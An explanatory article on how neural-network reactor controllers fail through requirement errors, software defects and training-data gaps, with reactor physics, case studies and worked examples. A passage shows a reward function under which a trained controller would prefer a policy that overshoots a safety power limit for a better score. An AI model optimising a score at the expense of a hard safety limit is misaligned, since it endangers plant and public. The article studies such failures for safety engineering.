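# How requirement errors, software defects and gaps in training data make nuclear AI controllers fail

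## What a learned reactor controller does and where such controllers are used

A learned reactor controller is a program that reads a nuclear plant's instruments and sets, or recommends, the next control action, such as moving a control rod. Its behaviour comes from a trained neural network, not from rules that engineers wrote by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a good score. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trace the idea back to at least the 1990s. Interest has grown because grids with a lot of wind and solar power need plants that change their output often, and because developers of small reactors hope to run them with few staff. Almost everything known about how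 these controllers behave comes from simulators.

### What there is to control

Most of the world's power reactors are pressurised water reactors. Water under high pressure flows through a core of uranium fuel and carries heat to a second circuit, which makes steam for a turbine. The heat comes from a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases two or three more neutrons, and some of those split further nuclei. Power holds steady when each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before. *Reactivity* measures the departure from that balance. If k is the ratio of one generation's size to that of the generation before, reactivity is ρ = (k − 1)/k, and power grows when ρ is above zero.

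A small share of the neutrons, written β, arrives late, because it comes from the decay of fission fragments and not from the split itself. Control depends on these stragglers. For PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, put β at about 0.75 per cent, in six groups with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to 52 seconds. They model power with the standard point kinetics equation:

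$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{\rho - \beta}{\Lambda}\, n + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lambda_i C_i$$

Here n is the neutron population, which power rises and falls with, Λ is the average time between generations, C_i is the amount of fragments in group i, and λ_i is their decay rate. While ρ is below β, the first term is negative, so power can rise only as fast as the late neutrons arrive, which leaves time to move a rod. Above β, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. They live between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of a second, so power rises too fast for any motor to move a rod in time.

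Operators change reactivity mainly with control rods and boron, both of which absorb neutrons. The rods enter the core from the top, and pushing them in lowers reactivity within seconds. The boron is dissolved in the cooling water as boric acid. Adding acid lowers reactivity and diluting the water raises it, fairly evenly through the core, but the effect takes many minutes or hours because the pumps have to exchange a lot of water.

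Xenon makes the job harder. Suppose a plant drops to half power for the night. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays with a half-life of about 6.6 hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. The amount of xenon, X, follows

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \gamma \Sigma_f \phi + \lambda_I I - \lambda_X X - \sigma \phi X$$

where φ is the neutron flux, I the amount of iodine, and the last term the xenon that neutrons burn away. (The term γΣ_fφ is the little that fission makes directly, and λ_X X is xenon's own decay.) When power drops, φ drops with it and the burning slackens at once, while the iodine left over from the day keeps turning into xenon. So xenon climbs for several hours and drags reactivity down, although nobody has touched a control. Later it falls and reactivity comes back. No instrument in ordinary use reads the xenon level directly. A controller that sees only the present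 power and rod position cannot distinguish a core with rising xenon from one with falling xenon.

Then there is the question of where in the core the power sits. Engineers express it as the *axial offset*, the difference between the power in the top and bottom halves divided by their sum:

$$AO = \frac{P_{top} - P_{bottom}}{P_{top} + P_{bottom}}$$

Rods inserted from the top push power towards the bottom of the core. Uneven power can overheat some of the fuel even when total power looks normal, so operators keep the offset within a band. Xenon also affects the offset, because it builds up in the half that has just lost power and pushes still more power into the other half. This can start a slow oscillation with a period of roughly a day. In the overnight example, rods act quickly but distort the power distribution, while boron leaves the distribution mostly unchanged but acts after a delay.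 The right amount of each keeps changing for hours.

### Control system and protection system

In normal operation, the *control system* handles all this and keeps the reactor at its intended operating point. The *protection system* is separate safety equipment with a much simpler task. It compares measurements such as neutron flux and coolant pressure with fixed limits and, when one crosses its limit, shuts the reactor down by letting the rods drop.

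A failure in the control system disturbs the plant. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, give the example of Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, where an incomplete handover of rod control from automatic to manual raised power and coolant pressure within about 40 seconds. Such an event may force a shutdown, but the protection system is still there as a backup. A protection system that fails to act does no harm until something else goes wrong, but the plant is then without its main automatic defence.

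Control failures can still cause harm. If the control and protection systems fail independently, the rate of unprotected events is roughly the rate at which the plant reaches a limit multiplied by the chance that protection fails when needed. A controller that drives the plant to its limits ten times as often makes such events ten times as likely, even if the protection system is unchanged. Most of the learned controllers in this literature are part of the control system.

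### One control step

A controller works in a loop, and each turn of the loop has the same few stages.

Sensors deliver readings: power, temperatures, pressures, flow, rod positions. Real readings are messy, and software has to clean them before a network can use them. In data from PUR-1, Theos and colleagues found noise, outliers and missing values, which they treat with filtering and interpolation. The ultrasonic sensor on their experimental rod sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects and reported a false position, so they smoothed its signal with a moving average and also moved the sensor. (Smoothing has a price, since an averaged reading lags behind the true one.)

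The software then rescales, or normalises, each reading, typically to a number between 0 and 1, so that a temperature in the hundreds does not outweigh a rod position of a few centimetres. *ISNPS Tech Report 105*, from a University of New Mexico project on a sodium-cooled microreactor, lists the plant variables and the rod position in both raw and normalised form. The network multiplies the rescaled numbers by its weights, adds the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this layer by layer. The final output is a number that represents a rod position or a rod movement. Conventional code converts that number back into centimetres or motor steps, checks it against any limits the engineers have set, and sends it to the actuator. The actuator moves the rod, the reactor responds, and the sensors take new readings.

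The whole loop must finish within a deadline, which is one second at PUR-1. In tests, encrypted transmission of the readings took about 390 milliseconds of that. The network is only a small part of the chain. Conventional software handles cleaning, scaling, unit conversion, limit checks and communication, and a mistake in any of them changes the command just as a bad network weight does.

The network can also share control with a conventional controller. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID* (2025), a learned signal supplements a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback rule, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The PID controller kept the plant stable when the learned signal failed.

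### Two ways of training the network

In *imitation*, the network copies an *expert controller*, a slower controller that works from a model of the plant. Model-predictive control is the usual kind of expert. At every step it predicts how the reactor would respond over some stretch of time and searches for the best sequence of actions within set limits. The version for PUR-1's experimental rod, for instance, has limits on power, on added reactivity and on the rate of power change. That search takes computing time. So the developers run the expert in a simulator over many situations, record each situation s together with the expert's action a, and adjust the weights θ to make the total squared error small:

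$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left\| f_\theta(s_i) - a_i \right\|^2$$

The trained network f gives an answer close to the expert's with a fraction of the computation, at least in situations like the recorded ones.

Lee and colleagues object that this is the wrong target for a reactor because several different rod movements can produce the same change of power, so closeness to one recorded action is not the same as success. Suppose that, from the same starting state, the records show experts inserting bank A (a group of rods that move together) by ten steps half the time and bank B by ten steps the other half. The squared error is then smallest when the network inserts each bank by five steps, which no expert did and which may have a different effect. Their network is a small language model that writes rod commands as text, and they judge it by running those commands in a simulator. They note that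 their results cover only a single-step task under normal simulated conditions, without sensor faults.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no expert. The network acts on a simulated reactor, a formula written by the developers scores the result, and training shifts the weights towards actions that score higher. The score, or reward, might subtract points for missing the demanded power, for a large axial offset and for unnecessary rod travel. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a long run, with later rewards usually counting for less. It takes place in a simulator because the network at first moves rods more or less at random. Lee and colleagues note that the method needs a very large number of trials, that small changes in the reward can change what the network learns, and that the result may not carry over to a different reactor. Reinforcement learning nevertheless did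 better than supervised learning from examples on the New Mexico microreactor model, according to *ISNPS Tech Report 106*.

With both methods, engineers express their intentions indirectly rather than writing them into the control rule. In imitation learning, they do this through the expert being imitated and the choice of recorded situations, and in reinforcement learning, through the reward and the simulator.

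### Three causes of unsafe commands

Mascherona and colleagues analysed what might go wrong when control passes between an AI system and a human operator. The possible faults they listed in the controller's software included wrong assumptions or requirements, software glitches, and training data with incomplete coverage.

- A *requirement error* is a missing, wrong or ambiguous statement of what the software must do, or a false assumption about the plant behind it. Say the developers write a reward for accurate power and forget axial offset. The network learns to hold total power beautifully with the rods deep in the core, and the bottom half runs too hot. The code and the training both did what the developers asked.
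- A *software defect* is a mistake in design or code that makes the software depart from its requirements. Say the plant software divides the rod position by the wrong full-travel length. Every position then reaches the network ten per cent too low, and a perfectly good network answers a question about a different reactor state.
- A *coverage gap* is a part of the *operating envelope* (the plant states, demands and equipment faults in which the controller has to work), or of what the plant can really do, that the training data represent poorly or not at all. Say every training run began with xenon at a settled level. One night the grid operator wants full power back six hours after a reduction, with xenon near its peak. Nothing in training constrained the network's output there.

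Engineers can tell these failures apart by what would fix them. A reward that leaves out axial offset has to be rewritten, because more training data will not correct it. A network that was never trained on xenon peaks needs data that includes them, even if its specification is flawless. The categories can overlap in practice, since a gap in the data may result from a requirement that nobody wrote down.

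Requirement errors, software defects and gaps in training data are *systematic* faults, unlike the wear and breakage that reliability engineers usually count. A relay fails unpredictably, and an identical relay beside it will probably keep working. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, as does every copy of it, so the failure recurs whenever the plant returns to the same condition. The failure therefore occurs as often as that condition does, and a thousand successful runs under other conditions provide little evidence of how often that will be.

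But "the same condition" has to include everything that affects the output. A defect that depends on the timing of two messages can look random to an operator who doesn't see the timing. Some designs also change as they run. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) describes a microreactor controller called ACORN whose models update online, so an investigator might need the weights from the moment of a failure to reproduce it.

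### Where things stand in late 2026

The test that has drawn the most attention took place at PUR-1. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced it on July 13. In September, Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) called what appears to be the same work a first for the United States. Computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia formed one loop that moved an auxiliary rod to even out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The team began with an automatic digital control loop and then added a reinforcement learning model.

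The published accounts don't establish whether a neural network chose the rod's movements. The laboratory describes a reinforcement learning model running in software that simulates the reactor, but reinforcement learning can work without a neural network, and its simplest forms use a table of scores. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the learning model itself as simulating the reactor, which would make it more of a predictor than a controller. Theos and colleagues list reinforcement learning among three control methods for what is very likely the same rod, but explain only the other two. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, presented a semi-autonomous design in March. In that design, neural networks help diagnose the reactor's state and forecast the effect of each candidate action, written rules limit the candidates,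 and a fuzzy logic system (a scoring scheme built on graded rules) picks one. Most current reinforcement learning uses a neural network, so one may well have chosen the movements in the later test, but this is an inference.

The test carried little risk. Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing* reports that PUR-1 produces about enough power for ten microwave ovens. The rod that Theos and colleagues describe is a sealed plastic container of indium foils on its own actuator, and it has only a slight effect on reactivity. Data leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and commands go only to the separate test rig. The reactor's own safety systems kept full authority throughout. The test shows that a remote automatic loop can trim the power of a real reactor. It provides almost no evidence about xenon, boron or axial offset, which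 hardly matter in a pool reactor of that size.

Other projects have not yet shown that they have got as far. Idaho National Laboratory has run ACORN on a simulated heat-pipe microreactor, and in March 2026 it had hardware demonstrations in progress, apparently at PUR-1 and a second research reactor. The laboratory is also working with the chip maker NVIDIA on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an AI-driven autonomous reactor, as POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reported in February.

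In the commercial industry, AI mostly handles text and monitoring. Theos and colleagues note that the American utility Exelon has trained a language model on old incident reports to find failure modes, and POWER's *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* describes a tool that speeds up licensing paperwork. Lee and colleagues list fault detection, signal checking and advice to operators as other areas of research and application. They say the field has systematically kept machine learning away from actuation, the step that moves equipment in the plant.

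None of the sources used here identifies a licensed power reactor in which a neural network acts on reactivity. Mascherona and colleagues make the broader claim that control of criticality by a machine, alone or shared with a human, "is yet to be seen". Taken literally, that is too strong, because their own Arkansas example involves automatic rod control, which plants have used for decades. They presumably mean more advanced automation, which would agree with Lee and colleagues. Both papers offer general statements by people in the field, not a plant-by-plant survey, so such a controller is unlikely but can't be ruled out.

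## Wrong assumptions in the requirements

Learned controllers have no known operating record at power reactors, so what engineers know about requirement errors comes from conventional software, much of it in spacecraft and factories. But these errors follow the same simple logic in a neural network.

### Three statements that have to fit together

The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published that line in 1997, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Zave recalls on her website that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some more basic questions. They begin by separating the *machine*, meaning the computer and its program, from the *environment*. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that follows the paper, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project. For a reactor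 controller, that means the core, the rods, the pumps, the instruments and the people in the control room.

Engineers then make three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, is a condition that people want to hold in the environment, such as a ceiling on the reactor's true power.
- The domain assumptions, D, describe how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine must do with the signals that cross the boundary.

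The design is sound if

$$D, S \vdash R$$

which means that the assumptions and the specification together imply the requirement. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

Even if the code satisfies S exactly, R can fail if D is false, because the argument that S ensures R depends on D. R can also fail if S is too weak to imply it, typically because someone left something out. R itself may also be an incomplete account of what people need. All of these are requirement errors, whereas code that departs from S is a software defect.

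*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a specification as giving programmers enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. This is useful because few programmers know reactor physics. But it also means that programmers, who read the specification most closely, are badly placed to notice when it rests on a mistake about the plant.

### A detector behind cold water

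For example, a controller might hold a pressurised water reactor at the power the grid operator demands, but never above 100 per cent. The numbers are illustrative.

- R: true power never exceeds 102 per cent.
- D: the neutron detectors read within one percentage point of true power.
- S: move the rods so that the reading stays within one point of the demand.

The argument works. The reading never goes above 101, so true power never goes above 102.

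But the detectors sit outside the reactor vessel and count the neutrons that leak out through a layer of incoming water. Cold water is denser than warm water and stops more of them. Suppose that each degree of cooling takes one per cent off the reading, and that a disturbance in the steam circuit cools the incoming water by five degrees. With true power at 100, the detectors now read 95. The controller withdraws rods until the reading is back at 100, and by then true power is 100/0.95, or about 105.3 per cent. The software has done exactly what its specification demanded, and R has failed. (Cooler water normally also raises reactivity in these reactors, so true power tends to climb just as the reading sags.)

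The protection system may not help if it uses the same detectors without a correction, because it then compares a reading of 100 with its own limit and leaves the rods where they are. The earlier estimate of unprotected events assumed that control and protection fail independently, but they do not if both rely on the same false assumption, however good the hardware is.

Repairing the specification is easy once somebody knows what is wrong. Let ΔT be the number of degrees by which the water has cooled since the detectors' last calibration. The corrected assumption is

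$$\text{reading} = P\,(1 - 0.01\,\Delta T)$$

where P is true power, and the new specification divides the reading by the bracket before it compares the result with the demand. R then follows again, provided that the temperature sensor is accurate, which is a new domain assumption. Plant engineers know this effect well and correct for it. The example supposes only that nobody who knew about it read the specification.

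*A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience* (Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, 2006), a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the US nuclear regulator, describes two views of software failure. In the software-centric view, failure is a property of the program alone, so this program did not fail. In the system-centric view, failure can be defined only in relation to the plant where the program runs. Chu and colleagues count any departure from expected behaviour as a failure, and warn that a program never fails if its function is defined narrowly enough. Their definition is more useful for safety, because the fuel is at 105 per cent whether or not the program is said to have failed.

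### Why the tests pass

*Verification* means checking a program against its specification. For the controller above, a tester might set the demand to 100, feed in a reading of 95, and check that the program withdraws rods. The program passes this test because it withdraws them as specified, even though the command is unsafe.

Testing in a simulator may not reveal the error either. If the simulator's programmers worked from the same documents, its detector model sets the reading equal to true power and leaves out the effect of cold water, so the team can run ten thousand simulated days without seeing the problem. Chu and colleagues write that if an error enters during requirements analysis, developers will implement it in the later stages and testing most likely won't reveal it, because testers find errors by comparing results with the requirements.

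Missing requirements are even harder to find than false ones. A reader may notice a false requirement, but a missing one produces no code to inspect and no test to fail. It doesn't lower requirements coverage, the usual measure of progress, either, because coverage counts only written requirements. A team with 200 written requirements and a passing test for each will report 100 per cent coverage even if the plant needed a 201st.

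Engineers can catch these errors by checking the requirements against something that doesn't rely on the same assumption. In the example, an engineer could compare the detector reading with a heat balance, which calculates reactor power from the flow and temperature of the water. The two would disagree as soon as the water cooled. Checking the requirements against the real plant in this way is called *validation*, and it depends on someone having a reason to make the comparison under the right conditions. If the water were at its usual temperature, the heat balance would agree with the detector and the error would go unnoticed.

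### How often requirements are to blame

The best-known count comes from Lutz (1993), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, which examined errors found during software integration and testing for two NASA probes, Voyager and Galileo. Lutz classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each, she looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake that introduced it, and the weakness in the development process that made that mistake likely.

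About half of these errors (52 per cent on Voyager, 47 per cent on Galileo) were behavioural faults, where the software had the function but performed it wrongly. Others were omissions, often of a check that incoming data were reasonable, or wrong values in a condition or limit. Wrong values were especially dangerous, as 73 per cent of them were safety-related. The main human cause of all these errors was a failure to recognise or understand a requirement, and nearly half of the safety-related errors with that cause involved a missing requirement. Mistakes at the interfaces between the software and the rest of the spacecraft came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers, rather than within them.

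In this sample, errors that did not affect safety more often came from the design stage, so the dangerous errors tended to start earlier.

Testing caught every error in Lutz's sample, so the sample can't show how many others survived to launch. The result is still consistent with the argument that tests miss requirement errors. One would expect false assumptions to surface in integration testing, because it connects the software to real hardware and to other teams' work, which weren't built on the programmers' assumptions. The sample also covers only two spacecraft from one organisation, and "nearly half" applies to one group of errors, not to all 209.

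Other counts give similar results. In *Out of Control*, the UK Health and Safety Executive classified 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by the stage at which the main cause arose. It attributed 44 per cent to specification and 15 per cent to design and implementation. The 44 per cent represents only 15 incidents, so classifying a few differently would change the figure considerably. NASA (2013) published an account by a team that had traced 130 root causes during an improvement exercise. The team attributed most of them, without giving an exact figure, to poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not to coding errors.

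*Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) argues that engineers keep discovering requirements for complex embedded systems, including spacecraft, during and after deployment. If that is right, a team can't eliminate requirement errors by working harder before it writes any code.

These counts suggest that requirements are a leading source of serious trouble in conventional control software, probably comparable with coding and design and perhaps larger. None of them gives a rate for nuclear plants. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) describes operating experience with nuclear digital control as limited and the classification of its failure modes as inconsistent.

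### Empty pipes at Palo Verde

A clear nuclear example of a false assumption involves pipes rather than software. Palo Verde, in Arizona, has three pressurised water reactors. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, emergency pumps first draw water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they switch to the water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. In July 2004 the operator, Arizona Public Service, found that a section of the suction piping from the sump had no water in it. If the pumps had switched to the sump, they might have drawn in air, and a pump full of air moves very little water.

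According to *EA-05-051*, an enforcement record of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Palo Verde looked for the problem after another plant reported finding a similar one. On July 31, the company reported the condition as one that could have prevented the plant from removing residual heat and limiting the consequences of a loss-of-coolant accident. By August 4, its staff had filled the pipes in all three units. At the company's request, the NRC held an enforcement conference on February 17, 2005.

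The NRC's special inspection included a site visit in late August and work on the plant's pump tests until December (NRC, 2005). The inspectors discussed the findings with the company on December 9, 2004. They preliminarily graded the finding "greater than green", where green means very low safety significance.

The event fits the scheme closely. R was that the pumps keep cooling the core after the switch. S specified which valves to open and which pumps to start when the tank ran low. D included the assumption that the pipe between the sump and the pump was full. Equipment that met S perfectly would have opened the valves on time and might have fed air to the pumps. The false assumption came to light only after word from another plant. No accident followed. The case shows how an operating plant can depend on a false assumption, but not how often software does.

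Palo Verde also had a software case, which is harder to interpret. Its core protection calculators are computers in the protection system that work out how close the fuel is to its limits. A 2005 finding concerned how they responded to failed inputs. Arizona Public Service had told the regulator, in a reply about an upgrade of these computers, that written requirements existed for both the whole system and its software. The mishandling of a failed sensor could therefore have come from requirements that described the wrong response, or from code that departed from correct requirements.

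### When the training data become the specification

All these cases involve a written specification that other people could have read, but much of a learned controller's specification may not be written down.

Conventional safety engineering assumes that a complete specification exists, with the right behaviour for every input, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the London safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Developers tend to use AI where no such specification is available, because the task needs human judgement or because nobody knows precisely what the best answer is. If someone could state the right output for every input, Adelard reasons, they could probably program it in the ordinary way. So the written requirement stays at a high level, and the developers assemble training examples that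 are supposed to meet it. Because those examples drive the system's behaviour, Adelard concludes that the training data provide its specification, and that this specification is likely to be inconsistent in places with what the designers had in mind.

This argument fits some reactor controllers better than others. When a network imitates a model-predictive controller, the right answer for every input is whatever that expert controller would have done. The developers use a network because the expert is slow, not because nobody can define the task. Many reactor requirements are also precise, such as a maximum power or a maximum rate of change, whereas "recognise a person in this picture" has no precise requirements. For imitation, the stronger version of Adelard's point is that agreement with the expert establishes only that the network meets S. It doesn't establish whether the expert itself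 keeps the plant safe, given what is true of the plant.

Training data also specify behavior less completely than a written requirement does. The requirement "Keep the reading within one point of the demand" applies to every reading, but a table of examples covers only the readings it contains. Between those readings, what the network does depends on its design and on the course of training. A reviewer also can't read a table as they would a sentence. In the detector example, the false assumption would be in one line of the simulator that generated the data, and every row would be consistent with it without stating it.

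The network would also be harder to repair than the conventional controller, which needed one extra division. The developers would have to correct the simulator, generate new data, retrain the network and repeat all the tests. Adelard points out that such a change affects the network's behaviour on all inputs, including those it used to handle correctly, and may well introduce new errors. Before retraining, the developers would need to check whether the network receives the water temperature at all. If it doesn't, two situations that need different rod movements can give it identical inputs, and no amount of new data will enable it to distinguish them. Someone has to notice that the list of inputs was wrong, which is a conventional requirement error.

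Adelard also notes that correct behaviour may not look correct. An AI system can reach its goal by a route that its developers didn't foresee, and its first moves may be indistinguishable from a failure. For example, a controller that anticipates the build-up of xenon after a reduction in power might start diluting the boron, which raises reactivity, while power is still falling. An operator who sees that could reasonably conclude that something has broken and step in. Unless a complete specification lets them look up the intended action, the operator or a reviewer has to judge it on its merits, perhaps within minutes.

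### A reward that permits a breach

In reinforcement learning, the reward function, which Adelard describes as the system's end goal, serves as the specification. This is a problem because a reward is a single score, while a safety requirement is usually a condition that must always hold.

Suppose demand jumps from 90 to 100 per cent at the start of an hour, and power must never exceed 103. The developers want close tracking, so they reward a small average deviation over the sixty minutes:

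$$J = -\frac{1}{60}\sum_{t=1}^{60} \left| P_t - 100 \right|$$

A controller could raise the reactor's power carefully, by one point a minute, or take it to 100 in two minutes, in which case the power overshoots and then settles.

| Minute | Careful: power | Careful: deviation | Fast: power | Fast: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 9 | 95 | 5 |
| 2 | 92 | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 93 | 7 | 106 | 6 |
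| 4 | 94 | 6 | 104 | 4 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 102 | 2 |
| 6–10 | 96 to 100 | 10 in total | 100 | 0 |
| 11–60 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **45** | | **17** |

The careful policy scores −45/60, or −0.75. The fast policy scores −17/60, or about −0.28, and so it wins, although it spends two minutes above the limit. Training that works as intended will favour it. (A real training run chooses among far more than two policies, and might find one that is both fast and safe. The reward permits the breach without making it inevitable.)

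A penalty of w points for each minute above 103 prevents the breach only if w is large enough for the size of the jump. With the penalty, the fast policy's total becomes 17 + 2w, which exceeds the careful policy's 45 once w is greater than 14. Suppose the developers set w to 20, and the grid operator then asks for a jump from 70 to 100. The careful policy, still climbing one point a minute, now accumulates 29 + 28 + … + 1 = 435 points of deviation. A fast policy that passes through 85 on its way to 100 and then overshoots as before accumulates 27, plus 40 in penalties. The fast policy again has the lower total despite the breach, and will unless w exceeds 204.

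The penalty of 20 reflected how much the developers cared about the limit, but it also contained an assumption about how far demand would jump. In Zave and Jackson's terms, that assumption belongs in D. Nobody wrote it there, and a reviewer who saw "penalty = 20" in the code could not have recognised it. The penalty resembles the wrong limit values that were often safety-related in Lutz's sample, but its right value depends on the whole range of situations the reactor will meet.

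Training maximises the expected score, so penalties for rare breaches are also averaged across runs. If a policy gains 28 points over a careful one in every run but breaches the limit in one run out of a thousand, the penalty for a breach must exceed 28,000 points for the careful policy to score higher on average. Penalties that large can make training unstable because one rare event can override everything else the network has learned, so developers have a reason to keep them smaller.

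As with conventional software, testing the trained network against its specification, in this case the score, would repeat the error because the network meets that specification. A tester who recorded the maximum power in each run would find the breach at once, but only if somebody had already realised that the maximum mattered and not the mean. Even then, a simulator that logs power once a minute can miss a twenty-second excursion. One job of a run-time guard is to enforce the limit separately from the reward, so that the network cannot trade a breach for a higher score.

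### Safety documents drafted by language models

A nuclear plant's requirements come partly from its licensing documents. For example, a safety analysis might assume that rods begin to drop within half a second of pressure crossing a limit, and a software engineer later turns that assumption into a requirement on the protection software. If the analysis is wrong, or another document restates it incorrectly, the requirement can be wrong even if the software team makes no mistake.

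In 2026 the US Department of Energy showed how a language model might produce such documents. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a department team used AI to convert an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licence application. The department said this took one day and would have taken a team of people four to six weeks. Idaho and Argonne national laboratories, Microsoft, the company Everstar and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took part. Rian Bahran, a deputy assistant secretary for reactors, said the method could transform how the industry prepares its submissions while upholding the highest standards of safety.

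The saving in drafting time is plausible, and this use of AI was comparatively safe because reviewers can check a conversion against the original. But the figures come from the department that ran the demonstration, and they measure only speed. FedScoop reported neither the number of errors nor the hours experts spent checking. Nicholas Buggs, an information-technology official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said that subject experts constantly validate the outputs when his agency uses AI, so much of the work may move from drafting to checking.

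The difficulty lies in reading the draft. Adelard warns that language models generate text that is "plausible yet wrong" and not always easy to detect. In the rod-drop example, the original might read "within half a second of the pressure crossing its limit" and the draft "within half a second of the signal reaching the computer". Both are fluent and sound like engineering, but the draft leaves out the delay in the sensor. Or the draft might drop the words "with all coolant pumps running". A reader who compares the two texts line by line will find either change, but a reader who has reached page 140 of 208 and sees only the draft may well miss it.

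Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, in a critique for the AI Now Institute, object that such projects treat licensing as a set of documents. They see it as a process in which engineers learn how a plant can fail by working through the analysis, then record what they learned in the application. On that view, the main loss is that engineers no longer do this work, and comparing the draft with its source doesn't reveal that loss. If the original analysis overlooked the effect of cold water on the detectors, a faithful conversion overlooks it too. An engineer who spent five weeks on the conversion might have asked about it.

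The importance of this depends on how often people who prepare applications find such gaps, and on whether anyone uses the weeks saved to look for them elsewhere. The demonstration does not establish either. It also concerned licensing text, not software requirements, so an error would have to go unnoticed in both the regulator's review and the software team's own reading before it reached a controller.

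## Ordinary software defects and why redundancy does not remove them

Correct requirements help only if the software meets them. For a learned controller, that software includes the code that trains the network and the conventional code around it. Engineers usually protect a plant against equipment failure by installing several copies of the equipment, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes.

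### From the sensor to the rod

Suppose a network was trained on coolant temperatures scaled so that 0 means 280 °C and 1 means 330 °C, but the plant software scales them so that 0 means 270 °C and 1 means 330 °C. At 300 °C, the network receives 0.5 instead of 0.4 and responds as if the coolant were at 305 °C. A check that every input lies between 0 and 1 would not catch the error.

Frozen inputs also look normal. If a data link stops and the software keeps supplying the last value, the power reading stays at, say, 78 per cent however far the control rods move, so a controller with a target of 80 per cent keeps withdrawing them. A time stamp on each reading lets software detect this, but the software must compare the stamp with the current time and respond safely when the reading is too old.

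Even recent readings can come from different moments. Software that combines the present power with a rod position from two seconds ago describes a state the reactor was never in. Delays inside the logic can also be wrong. An NRC notice on software-based systems reports a time-delay error at Indian Point 3 in New York, in connection with a routine test of a backup system on December 31, 1992.

Some defects take weeks to appear, so a one-hour test will not reveal them. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, adding a small number to a very large one can leave the large one unchanged. A clock that uses the common 32-bit floating-point format and advances by a tenth of a second at a time will stop after about three weeks, when the total is too large for a tenth to change it. If the software estimates xenon from elapsed time, that estimate stops updating too.

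Restarts cause a related problem. Suppose the control computer reboots six hours after a reduction in power, and the program starts its xenon estimate at the steady full-power value. The code then runs correctly but from a wrong value, and the estimate may take a day or more to recover.

A limit on rod movement protects the plant only if the code applies it in the right units. Suppose one motor step moves the rod a millimetre and the limit is ten steps. If the code applies the limit before it converts centimetres into steps, a command of 8 centimetres passes because 8 is less than ten, and the motor makes 80 steps.

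### Defects that training hides

Defects can also enter a learned controller through the simulator and training program used to produce its weights, where they are harder to see.

Software defects can corrupt the labels, which in imitation learning are the expert controller's actions. In difficult situations the expert's search may run out of time. If it then returns "no movement" by default and the recording script saves that as the expert's choice, the network learns to do nothing in the situations that most need action. The training program can also pair each plant state with the action from the next row of the table. Successive actions are usually similar, so the error score stays low. The test data come from the same script and contain the same mistake, so the network passes the test.

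A simulator defect can be even more misleading. The decay rate of iodine-135 is ln 2 divided by its half-life of 6.6 hours, or about 0.105 per hour. A programmer who forgets the ln 2 gets 0.152, so the simulated iodine turns into xenon 1.44 times as fast as it should, and the xenon peak after a power reduction comes too early. A network trained on this simulator learns to compensate too early, but it shows excellent control when tested on the same simulator.

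Engineers would have a better chance of noticing the simulator's fault with a conventional controller. If the controller's rules came from correct physics, it would perform badly on the faulty simulator because the two describe the plant differently, and engineers would look for the reason. Training adjusts a controller's weights until that disagreement is gone. The deployed program may then contain no incorrect line, so finding the mistake takes an independent check, as it does with a false assumption in the requirements.

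Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well in the simulator, including moves that only a simulator defect makes possible. If simulated control rods jump instantly to their commanded position, the trained policy may depend on rod speeds that no motor can deliver.

The last step is conversion to plant hardware. Developers usually train the network with 32-bit numbers, while a small industrial processor may store each number in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. If the output covers rod movements from 50 millimetres in to 50 millimetres out, the smallest movement is about 0.4 millimetres, so a correction of 0.15 millimetres rounds to zero. Power drifts until the correction is large enough to register, and then the rod moves too far. Conversion can also change the order of the inputs or lose the scaling constants. Engineers can run the same recorded inputs through both versions and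 compare the outputs, which catches gross errors but tests only those inputs.

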